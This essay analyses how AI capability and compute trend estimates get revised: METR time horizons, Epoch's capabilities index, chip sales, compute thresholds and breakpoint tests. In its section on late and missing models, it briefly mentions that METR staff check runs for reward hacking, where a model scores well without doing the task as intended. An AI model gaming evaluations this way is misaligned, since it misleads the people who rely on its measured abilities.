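In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That is narrower than the interval for Opus 4.6, but it doesn't mean METR measured the stronger model better, because the upper ends of both intervals lie far beyond the longest task, where the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR issued its warning about values above 16 hours on the same day.

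The shortage predates these models. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range the frontier moved through in 2025. METR's January 2026 release raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it.

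METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual values, because an unusually easy or hard task affects all the models. Even so, in a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

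### The regularization mistake and other choices

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a regularization mistake that had exaggerated growth in its horizon estimates. A penalty on β² had pulled β towards zero and flattened the curve. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, so the data fix the upper part of the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the data fix the lower part, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The penalty therefore raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones.

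METR found that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. That is a drop of about 0.27 doublings, or five weeks of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR published its January doubling times, including the 131 days, before the correction, so the corrected ones should be somewhat longer.

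The same analysis tried other reasonable choices, and Opus 4.6 moved the most because it was closest to the end of the task set.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Original, with the regularization mistake | about 14.5 hours |
| Corrected | 12.0 hours |
| Corrected, counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Corrected, adjusted for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
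| Corrected, using only the tasks METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |
| Corrected, using only private tasks and adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

The third row is counterintuitive because a better record produces a lower horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which the logistic curve treats as nearly impossible. Fitting those failures requires a shallower slope, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing them makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

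The private-only figure is lower mainly because of RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in AI research engineering. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at optimization problems, and that a few such tasks can change the result substantially.

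The noise adjustment addresses errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of people's attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve those tasks. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise and extrapolating back to zero noise. It could not rule out a true reduction in the horizons anywhere from zero to 60%.

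Other corrections go the opposite way. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who failed. ErnestScribbler found that including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, so it would be wrong to treat the lowest row of the table as the accurate figure. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices.

Whether an error grows with task length matters more for a trend than the error's size. METR measured people's times on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks are too high, they inflate only the newest models' results, and the trend appears to accelerate. METR's Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler also warned that METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, and asked METR for the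 data to test this.

### Late and missing models

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. The roughly one thousand runs could in principle finish in a day, but METR first has to choose suitable software for the model to work through, then restart runs that break. Finally, people check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

The delay can be much longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but METR didn't add its horizon until 4 February 2026. That horizon was about six hours, longer than the five hours of Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 was therefore already public when Ajeya Cotra made a forecast in mid-January from a record of about five hours. A forecaster who now rebuilds the January data by selecting every model released before 14 January would include GPT-5.2 and get a dataset that nobody had at the time.

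Some models never get a time horizon estimate. METR prioritizes evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In a frontier series, the newest values are too low if a record-setting model is missing. This partly offsets the upward bias from lucky scores, but forecasters can't know by how much. The strongest models are also more likely to be missing because the test has too few hard tasks to measure them, which can make a series flatten at its end.

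That may already be happening. In early September 2026 the latest entry in METR's log of updates was still the one for Mythos Preview on 8 May. Four months is nearly one doubling on the post-2023 trend. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models' abilities that could speed up AI research, and includes an appendix of time horizon diagnostics. Fitting a trend now requires such diagnostics as well as the horizons themselves. Fithian had recommended reading the two together, especially once a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

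### Time Horizon 1.1 as a revision study

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released on 29 January 2026, is the best available example of a revised AI trend because METR published the new values alongside those from the original version, Time Horizon 1.0.

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the set from 170 to 228. It also corrected 53 tasks, mostly because they had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors, and 26 of these got new human time estimates. It moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had one under version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

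The revisions lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and the November 2023 version by 57%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, rose by only 7%. Among later models, o3 rose by 29%, GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Nearly all the new values lay inside the old intervals, so no single revision looks alarming, but together they make the trend line steeper.

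| Estimation window starts | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first and last models in each window explain much of this pattern. In the 986 days between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes in the old estimates, or 5.7 doublings, and from 3.5 to 320 minutes in the new ones, or 6.5 doublings. The revision therefore shortened the doubling time between those two models from 172 days to 151. From GPT-2 in February 2019, whose horizon was about two seconds, to Opus 4.5, the rise was 13.1 doublings in the old estimates and 13.2 in the new ones, so the doubling time changes by only two days.

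A least squares fit also uses the models in between, and a model's influence on the slope is proportional to its distance from the average release date. In the window from 2023, the two GPT-4 versions are the earliest points, so lowering them makes the line steeper. They account for more than half of the change. In the window from 2019, they lie close to the average date, so lowering them barely changes the slope.

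The whole-period figure was also stable because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-estimating them. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have most of the influence on the slope because they are the points farthest from the average date. The agreement at 196 days is therefore weak evidence of how the new tasks would have changed the early trend.

The window from 2024 excludes both versions of GPT-4, so something else must explain why its doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The revision lowered the time horizon of GPT-4o, near the start of the window, from about nine minutes to about five, and raised those of o3 and GPT-5, near the end. The window is short and contains few models, so each of these changes has a large effect on the trend.

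METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. The intervals support this. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas version 1.1 kept 155 of the original 170, 53 of them with changes. A shift this large is surprising with so much overlap. Changing the task set can't show whether progress since 2023 really is faster than the older trend.

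### Separating the causes of a revision

Because METR changed the tasks and the software together, it ran some models in all four combinations. These are the horizons for o3.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The total revision is +27%. If we change the software first, it accounts for −17% and the tasks for +53%. If we change the tasks first, they account for +23% and the software for +3%. Both breakdowns are arithmetically correct, so a forecaster who reports one should also give the order. Part of the difference between them is chance, because each cell comes from its own set of runs.

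METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks, probably because Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them. The other three models it compared on those tasks showed no significant difference. From these extra runs, METR concluded that the software explains a fairly small share of the revisions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index changes method

Epoch AI's change to the ECI on 4 November 2026 had a much smaller effect. The old method gave a best estimate and an interval for each model's capability. Barry described the new method, which is Bayesian and gives a probability distribution. Epoch can now give the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

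Bogaart and colleagues report that scores moved by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and that no frontier model's score changed notably. Yet they give Astra a score of 169, three points higher than Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported in September in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that difference is about two and a half months of progress.

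The change of method probably does not explain all of it. An average shift of one point could include a shift of three at the top, because Epoch AI planned to keep its two reference scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, fixed as it added benchmarks. If a new method shrank the estimated gap between those two models by 8% and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would stay at 150, a model at 140 would move to about 141, and a model at 166 would move to 169. But that would also have raised other leading models by two or three points, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's statement that none changed notably.

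The index can also change when the method stays the same. Benchmark results for a new model arrive over weeks, and Epoch recalculates the index each time. Astra's extra points may come from results that Epoch did not have in September. Settling this would require running both methods on the benchmark data as they stood just before 4 November.

Astra's revision also cuts Claude Fable 5.2's lead from eight points to five, or from nearly seven months of progress to a little over four.

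The new method is also less dependable for the newest models, because their estimates depend heavily on how perfect scores are treated. Tim H (2026) drew attention to that treatment in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so the analyst has to replace a perfect score with something slightly lower. The choice matters because 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 and 99.9% to odds of 999 to 1. The strongest models get most of the perfect scores, so the choice affects their estimates most.

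### Keeping vintages

The first step in tracing revisions is to save a dated copy of the whole dataset at every update and never overwrite an old one. Many sources show only their current values, though METR's public repository contains the data for both versions of its time horizon.

Each entry needs two dates: the day the developer released the model and the day its score became public. The release date sets the model's position on the chart. The publication date determines which vintages include the model, and would have kept GPT-5.2 out of the mid-January dataset. The entry should also include the interval, the version of the test and any warning from the publisher. Models without a score should be listed too, with their release dates, so that a gap at the end of the series isn't mistaken for a lack of progress.

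The second step is to log every change with its cause. For the two capability series, a log covering 2026 would include these entries.

| Date | Change | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Time Horizon 1.1 replaces 1.0 | New method and corrected data | Doubling time since 2023 falls from 165 to 131 days |
| 4 February | METR adds GPT-5.2 | Late observation | Record rises from about five to about six hours |
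| 20 February | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6 | New observation | Record rises to about 14.5 hours |
| 3 March | METR fixes its regularization | Correction | Opus 4.6 falls to 12 hours |
| 8 May | METR adds Claude Mythos Preview | New observation, with a warning | Values above 16 hours become unreliable |
| 4 November | ECI becomes Bayesian | New method | Scores move by about one point on average |

The log shows that the record rose from six hours in early February to 14.5 hours because of one new model, then fell by 2.5 hours because of a correction, with no change in any model's abilities. Without the log, someone comparing early February with late March would see only that the record had doubled to 12 hours.

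The third step is to recompute the trend on every vintage, changing one thing at a time. The forecaster first runs the old code on the new data to isolate the effect of the data, then runs the new code on the same data to isolate the effect of the method. If the publisher has re-estimated only some models, the fair comparison uses the models in both versions. The forecaster sometimes has to use old values for the rest, as with GPT-2, and the log should record which ones.

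Repeating this at each update produces a series of doubling times, each with the date on which a forecaster could have known it. The changes between them directly measure how far the estimate tends to move, including for reasons that a bootstrap leaves out. METR's January release alone changed the post-2023 doubling time by 34 days, which is three-quarters of the distance between the old estimate and the upper end of its 95% interval.

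## Choosing how far back to fit a compute trend

Even with a complete, dated copy of the data, a forecaster has to decide where to start the fit. The choice matters a lot for compute because compute series go back further than most capability series and their growth has changed pace several times. Published doubling times for training compute have ranged from 3.4 months to about ten months, largely because researchers chose different periods and models.

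### Short windows and long ones

A fitted slope is a weighted average of the growth from each observation to the next. With n evenly spaced points, the growth from point i to point i + 1 has a weight of

6i(n − i)/(n(n² − 1))

An old growth spurt raises the fitted slope most when it lies in the middle of the window, where growth gets the most weight. A forecaster who keeps the spurt in the window will predict faster growth than the newest data support. Dropping the old data removes that bias but leaves fewer points, so noise has more influence on the slope.

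Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that forecasters can make more accurate forecasts by using some data from before a break, even if they know when the break happened. The old data bias the estimate towards the old growth rate, but they also reduce its variance.

The simplest case is a growth rate that was constant, apart from independent noise with standard deviation σ, until it changed by δ. The forecaster has n₂ periods since the change, adds the n₁ periods just before it, and averages them all. The mean squared error of the estimated growth rate is

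(n₁δ/(n₁ + n₂))² + σ²/(n₁ + n₂)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Their sum is smallest at

n₁ = n₂σ²/(2n₂δ² − σ²)

If the denominator is zero or negative, the change is too small to matter and the forecaster should use all the old data. With eight periods since the change and a δ of half σ, the formula gives 2.7 old periods. In this case, adding three old periods cuts the mean squared error by 12% compared with using none, while adding 24 raises it by 38%.

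In practice the forecaster knows neither the date of the change nor its size. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed choosing the window that would have best predicted the most recent observations, or combining forecasts from windows of several lengths. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, found that averaging forecasts over windows had a smaller typical error than using a single window, for all but the smallest changes. Averaging also spares the forecaster from defending one starting date, but it can't help if every window misses the change.

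### Estimates of training compute since 2018

The first widely quoted estimate came from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018). It plotted about 15 landmark systems and found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. The series ran from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017 that used about 300,000 times as much compute. That increase is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months.

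AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data by playing millions of games against itself, which took far more compute than other systems of the time. Lyzhov (2021) pointed out in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that later models had fallen well short of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time would have meant about 550 times as much. The doubling time is 4.8 months from AlexNet to GPT-3 and 5.0 months from AlexNet to GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The GPT-4 figure uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

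Sevilla, Heim, Ho and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 notable systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months. HumanProgress still quotes that figure, along with a doubling time of roughly six months for the years since. A single trend line through the whole history would have fitted neither period. They also separated out a group of unusually large models that began to appear in late 2015. Compute for these models doubled every 9.9 months, but that estimate rested on only 16 models.

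In May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that compute had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, as Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Epoch's dashboard put growth since 2020 at fivefold a year in both February and November 2026. The table converts growth rates into doubling times where necessary.

| Published | Models in the fit | Window | Doubling time | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
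| May 2018, OpenAI | About 15 landmark systems | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | None published |
| February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues | 72 systems of ordinary size | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues | 16 unusually large systems | Late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |
| May 2024, Epoch AI | Frontier models | From 2010 | 5.2 to 6.0 months | (range of estimates) |
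| November 2026, Epoch AI | Top five language models | From 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.6 to 6.0 |

Of these real-time estimates, OpenAI's was too fast in hindsight, and the 2022 estimate for large systems now looks too slow. The 2022 interval excludes Epoch's current figure, although Epoch selected its models differently. Both estimates were fitted to a short window and a few models at the top of the range, where one unusual system can tilt the trend line.

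The components of a trend also need to be fitted to the same period as the trend itself. Heffernan presents the fivefold growth as the product of more chips per cluster (1.7 times a year), longer training runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times), but these rates multiply to only 3.6. They cannot fully account for the fivefold figure because Epoch fitted them to models since 2018, whereas that figure covers growth since 2020.

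### What people projected from the 2018 figure

Ryan Carey, writing for the research project AI Impacts in 2018, argued that rising costs would end the trend within about 3.5 to 10 years. In a report also called *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated that if the 3.4-month doubling continued, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP before 2030.

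Compute per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a dollar buys 1.32 times as much each year. If training compute grows 11.5-fold a year, training cost grows 11.5/1.32, or 8.7-fold. Outside estimates put GPT-3's training cost at about $5 million in 2020. At that growth rate, the cost would reach $25 trillion a little over seven years later.

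Lohn and Musser meant this to show that the trend could not last, and they were right. But their starting point was already out of date in January 2022, because GPT-3 had been public for a year and a half and was far below the line. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Over five years, that rate produces an 80-fold increase, compared with about 50,000-fold at 8.7-fold a year.

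The compute projection missed by a similar margin. Extending the 3.4-month trend from AlphaGo Zero to March 2023 gives more than 4,000 times the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. With a six-month doubling time, the same projection is still about 15 times too high. The remaining error comes from the starting point, since AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other developers were using.

### Two estimates of chip sales

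In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chip sales had doubled every seven months since 2022, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The October estimate, published in Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, was below that interval, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a window that leaves out the surge of 2023.

Epoch's January and October estimates have different headlines, but both track the computing power sold in each quarter, in H100-equivalents, so a changed definition doesn't explain the difference between them. The January page described its figure as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the whole stock of chips, but Epoch calculated it by fitting a log-linear regression to the quarterly sales.

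The fitting window explains most of the difference. Epoch's January page includes a table, generated on 28 January, of its estimates for every chip and quarter, so anyone can refit the trend from different starting dates. The fits below all end in the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter.

| First quarter in the fit | Quarters | Growth per year, Nvidia chips only | Growth per year, all makers |
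|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 14 | 3.3× | 3.9× |
| Q1 2023 | 11 | 3.2× | 3.8× |
| Q3 2023 | 9 | 2.7× | 3.1× |
| Q1 2024 | 7 | 2.7× | 2.7× |
| Q3 2024 | 5 | 2.7× | 2.8× |
| Q1 2025 | 3 | 2.0× | 2.1× |

Starting the fit in 2024 gives 2.7-fold growth using data that Epoch already had in January, so the later start accounts for about two thirds of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from quarters added since January, corrections to earlier quarters, or both. Separating these effects would require the October version of the table. The gap between 2.7 and 2.5 could also be noise, since a standard 90% interval for the seven-quarter fit runs from about 2.5 to 3.0.

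The formula for choosing old data supports Epoch's later starting date. The natural logarithm of Nvidia's sales rose by an average of 0.44 a quarter in 2023 and 0.24 a quarter after that, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The drop is about twice the standard deviation, so the formula recommends keeping well under one quarter of the 2023 data. Averaging the logarithmic growth rates from all six windows in the Nvidia column also gives 2.7-fold growth and doesn't require deciding when the surge ended.

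### Problems at both ends of the chip data

For the long windows, the last column of the table is higher than the Nvidia column because the set of chipmakers it covers changes partway through. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from about 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch considered the effect on growth minimal because the late additions made up less than 10% of cumulative production as of the first quarter of 2024. However, they made up 25% of the computing power sold in that quarter. Adding them creates a jump in sales near the middle of the 14-quarter window, where a jump affects the fitted trend most.

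Epoch marks its figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 as incomplete. They stop around the end of October for Nvidia and Google, because those companies' sales come from financial reports that don't follow calendar quarters. If a forecaster includes the quarter anyway, the all-makers estimate falls from 2.7 to 1.8 when the fit starts in 2024, but only from 3.9 to 3.4 when it starts at the beginning of 2022, so the longer window is much less sensitive to the mistake. Since 3.4 is close to Epoch's published 3.3, the January fit may have included that partial quarter.

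The intervals are also narrower than they should be. Epoch spreads sales evenly when a company's reporting periods don't match calendar quarters, and some entries are half-year or annual estimates split into equal parts. For example, the table lists 125,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in every quarter of 2024 and 425,000 in each of the first two quarters of 2025. Neighbouring quarters therefore share errors, and 14 quarters contain less information than 14 independent measurements. The interval of 2.7 to 4.1 also depends on constant growth from 2022 onward, which the 2023 surge contradicts.

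### Is growth slowing further?

Epoch AI suspects a further slowdown since 2024. The evidence for it is not statistically significant, but growth in the stock of chips may also have slowed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in a year. That year ran to the second quarter of 2026, according to a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch's January table puts the stock a year earlier at 12.6 million H100-equivalents, so buyers would have added about 20 million in the latest year, about 2.2 times the 9 million added the year before. This calculation combines data from January and November, though, and any correction to the 2025 figures would change it.

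Epoch's other explanation is a lull between chip generations. Epoch says Nvidia's Hopper chips drove the surge of 2023, and their successor, Blackwell, reached large volumes in early to mid-2025. In the January table, total computing power sold rose by 40% in the last quarter of 2024 and by 43% in the next, as Blackwell arrived. Growth then dropped to 12%. A window that ends just before a new generation arrives will tend to understate the trend, and one that ends mid-launch will overstate it. Ideally, a window would begin and end at the same stage of the cycle, but a cycle lasts about two years, so there have been few since 2022.

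A single maker's figures can also jump from one quarter to the next. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's third-quarter 2026 shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents, double the quarter before. The January table puts Google's total for the third quarter of 2025 at 0.8 million, so growth over the full year was 2.5-fold, in line with the trend.

A similar question arose about another series in 2025, when the investment firm Air Street Capital asked whether mentions of AI chips in research papers were showing their first real slowdown after six years of growth. A year later, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) called it a pause, because the projected count for 2026 was 10.7% higher than for 2025 and slightly above the 2024 peak. That conclusion is also provisional, since it relied on papers published before June.

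### What the difference does to a forecast

If sales grow 3.3-fold a year, they will be 36 times as large after three years, compared with 16 times at 2.5-fold. The January interval implies a range of 20 to 69 times, so the October estimate leads to an outcome that was unlikely under the January one. Tenfold growth takes 1.9 years at the faster rate and 2.5 years at the slower one.

An estimate can circulate for a long time. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 repeated the 3.3-fold figure, and Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* passed it on in the middle of the year. Someone who forecast sales from that article would probably not have known that the window behind the figure included the 2023 surge.

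Forecasters can also apply a growth rate to the wrong quantity. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues projected about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, starting from about 20 million in 2026 and assuming a doubling time of nine months. Epoch's nine months refers to computing power, which rises mostly because each chip does more. In the January table, chip sales rose 20%, from 2.3 million in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.7 million a year later, while the computing power sold grew 2.9-fold. The projection makes sense only if a "chip" means an H100-equivalent.

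Different measures of the same hardware can also grow at different rates. Li's 4.6-fold growth is for the capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. The Russian summary gives that figure a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 and adds that Epoch expects growth to slow. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth in Nvidia's total available computing power at 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The headline figures of 2.3, 3.3, 2.5 and 4.6 cover different windows and three different quantities, so their sequence is not evidence that growth accelerated, slowed and accelerated again.

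### Counting models above a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so regulators need to know how many models will exceed that threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the total compute that developers would spend on training and divided it among models of different sizes, based on how developers had divided it in past years. They forecast, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in a US export rule that the Commerce Department moved to rescind in May 2025, the range was 45 to 148.

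They also found that the number of new models over a fixed threshold would rise each year. GPT-4 was the first model Epoch placed above 10²⁵ FLOP, and by mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30.

These counts depend heavily on how fast the frontier grows, because the number of smaller models above a fixed threshold depends on how far the frontier has moved past it. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 1.4 years. At OpenAI's 2018 rate, that would take less than a year. Even Epoch's current interval of fourfold to sixfold annual growth puts the largest run at 64 to 216 times its present size after three years.

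Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and captures every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 captured models a year from 2025 to 2028. Faster growth raises the threshold along with the models' compute, so this count depends much less on the choice of window. A regulator who wanted a predictable workload would prefer this threshold, although it would eventually exempt models as powerful as those it once covered.

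### When developers don't publish their compute

Many leading developers no longer publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate a model's training compute. This weakens all the training compute estimates and, to a lesser extent, the chip data. OpenAI released no such details for GPT-4, the first model to cross the European threshold, so outsiders had to estimate its training compute.

One way to do so is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If a developer trained a model on 100,000 of them for 90 days at 35% of peak speed, the total would be

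100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds × 0.35 = 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the true fraction is between 25% and 50%, the result is between 1.9 and 3.9 × 10²⁶. That is a factor of two, or five months of progress on Epoch's trend, not counting uncertainty in the number of chips or the length of the run. The number of chips is often uncertain too. Epoch AI had to estimate OpenAI's computing capacity from its disclosed data center power, and had no good estimate for each of the five largest frontier developers.

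Independent errors of this size have little effect on a trend fitted over a long window. If a fit to 30 models spread evenly over six years gives fivefold growth a year, halving the newest model's estimate lowers the growth rate by less than 2%. A shared error matters far more. If the analyst has underestimated the compute of every model from the last two years by half, perhaps by assuming training runs that are too short, fivefold growth appears to be 4.3-fold. Growth also appears too slow when the newest record-setting models are missing and weaker ones take their places in the top five.

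Secrecy therefore tends to make recent growth look slower, and shortening the window makes the distortion worse. If a forecaster fits only the last two years of that example, the halving affects every model equally, so the slope is right but the level is too low by a factor of two. If the fit covers the last four years, half the estimates are wrong and growth appears to be about 3.9-fold. An analyst who sees compute growth slow should check how many of the newest values were disclosed before concluding that developers are scaling up more slowly.

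## Deciding whether a capability trend has changed

A forecaster who starts a fit in 2024 assumes that the trend changed around then. That was easy to justify for chip sales, because growth in 2023 was so extreme. A change is harder to establish in capability series. The ECI frontier has had only about twenty record models since late 2021, and a few high scores in a row can look like a faster trend. Over the past year, estimates of the new rate of capability growth from Epoch AI, Anthropic and METR have ranged from 1.4 to 4.3 times the old rate.

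### A line with one bend

The usual tool is a piecewise linear fit, which lets the line change slope at one date, the breakpoint:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ, where the last term is zero, and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. If an index gains 8 points a year before the breakpoint and 15 after it, the ratio is 15/8, or about 1.9. For a time horizon, where y is a logarithm, a ratio of 1.9 means the doubling time has fallen to a little over half its old length.

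For a given τ, least squares estimates a, b and c together. To choose τ, the forecaster tries many dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

A bent line can't fit worse than a straight one, because it becomes a straight one when c = 0. The forecaster therefore has to ask whether the better fit is worth the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) puts a price on them:

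BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters. The lower value wins. A straight line has two parameters and a bent one has four, since τ counts as well. With 17 points each parameter costs ln 17, or 2.8, so the bend has to lower the first term by 5.7 to pay for itself. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges only 2 per parameter, so it accepts bends more readily.

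### Why the best date looks better than it is

If a trend has not changed, a forecaster who tests for a bend at a date fixed in advance, using the 5% level, will still find a "significant" bend one time in twenty because of noise. A forecaster who tests every date and keeps the most significant result will find a false bend more often than that, so the usual threshold is too lenient.

*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives thresholds for detecting a change whose date is not known in advance. The test statistic is the estimated change divided by its standard error, squared. In a large sample, it has to exceed 3.84 if the date was fixed beforehand, but almost 9 if one coefficient may change anywhere in the middle 70% of the data. The threshold is lower for a line that bends without a gap, because moving the bend by a few weeks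 hardly changes the fit. For evenly spaced points and a bend anywhere in the middle 80%, a standard bound puts it at about 6.8.

BIC accounts for the search over τ only roughly, by counting τ as one more parameter. By the same bound, if the trend never changed, choosing by BIC with 17 points would still select the bent line up to one time in six, and choosing by AIC up to one time in three.

### A jump or a new slope

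Fitting a bent line assumes that the slope changed at the breakpoint without a jump in level. Often it is just as plausible that the level jumped and the slope stayed the same. A single new record far above the old line fits either explanation, but the test may also have overstated that model's capability.

Only later models can show whether the trend has changed, and the number needed depends on how widely scores scatter around the trend. Record models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024 scatter by about 1.2 points. If a new record appears every two months, the standard error of a slope fitted to the first two models after the change is about 10 points a year. It falls to 5 with three models, 3.2 with four and 2.3 with five. If the old slope was 14 points a year, three models are enough to detect a doubling. Detecting a 50% increase takes four or five, which means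 waiting six to eight months after the change.

### Epoch's breakpoint of April 2024

The best-documented search for a change in trend used the ECI. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record, and tested 5,000 possible breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

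The bent line had a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4 for the straight one, and an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8. Those AIC values imply that the bend removed about 42% of the squared error. If Epoch had fixed the date of the bend in advance, a bend that strong would have come up by chance less than 1% of the time. Allowing for Epoch's search for the best date raises that to about 4%, so the bend is still significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly. The calculation also assumes that the errors of neighbouring models are independent, which they probably aren't, since those models are scored on many of the same benchmarks.

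Epoch also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times with replacement. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on any single unusual model, but it can't show whether the bend arose by chance, because if the 17 records happened to look bent, most samples drawn from them will too.

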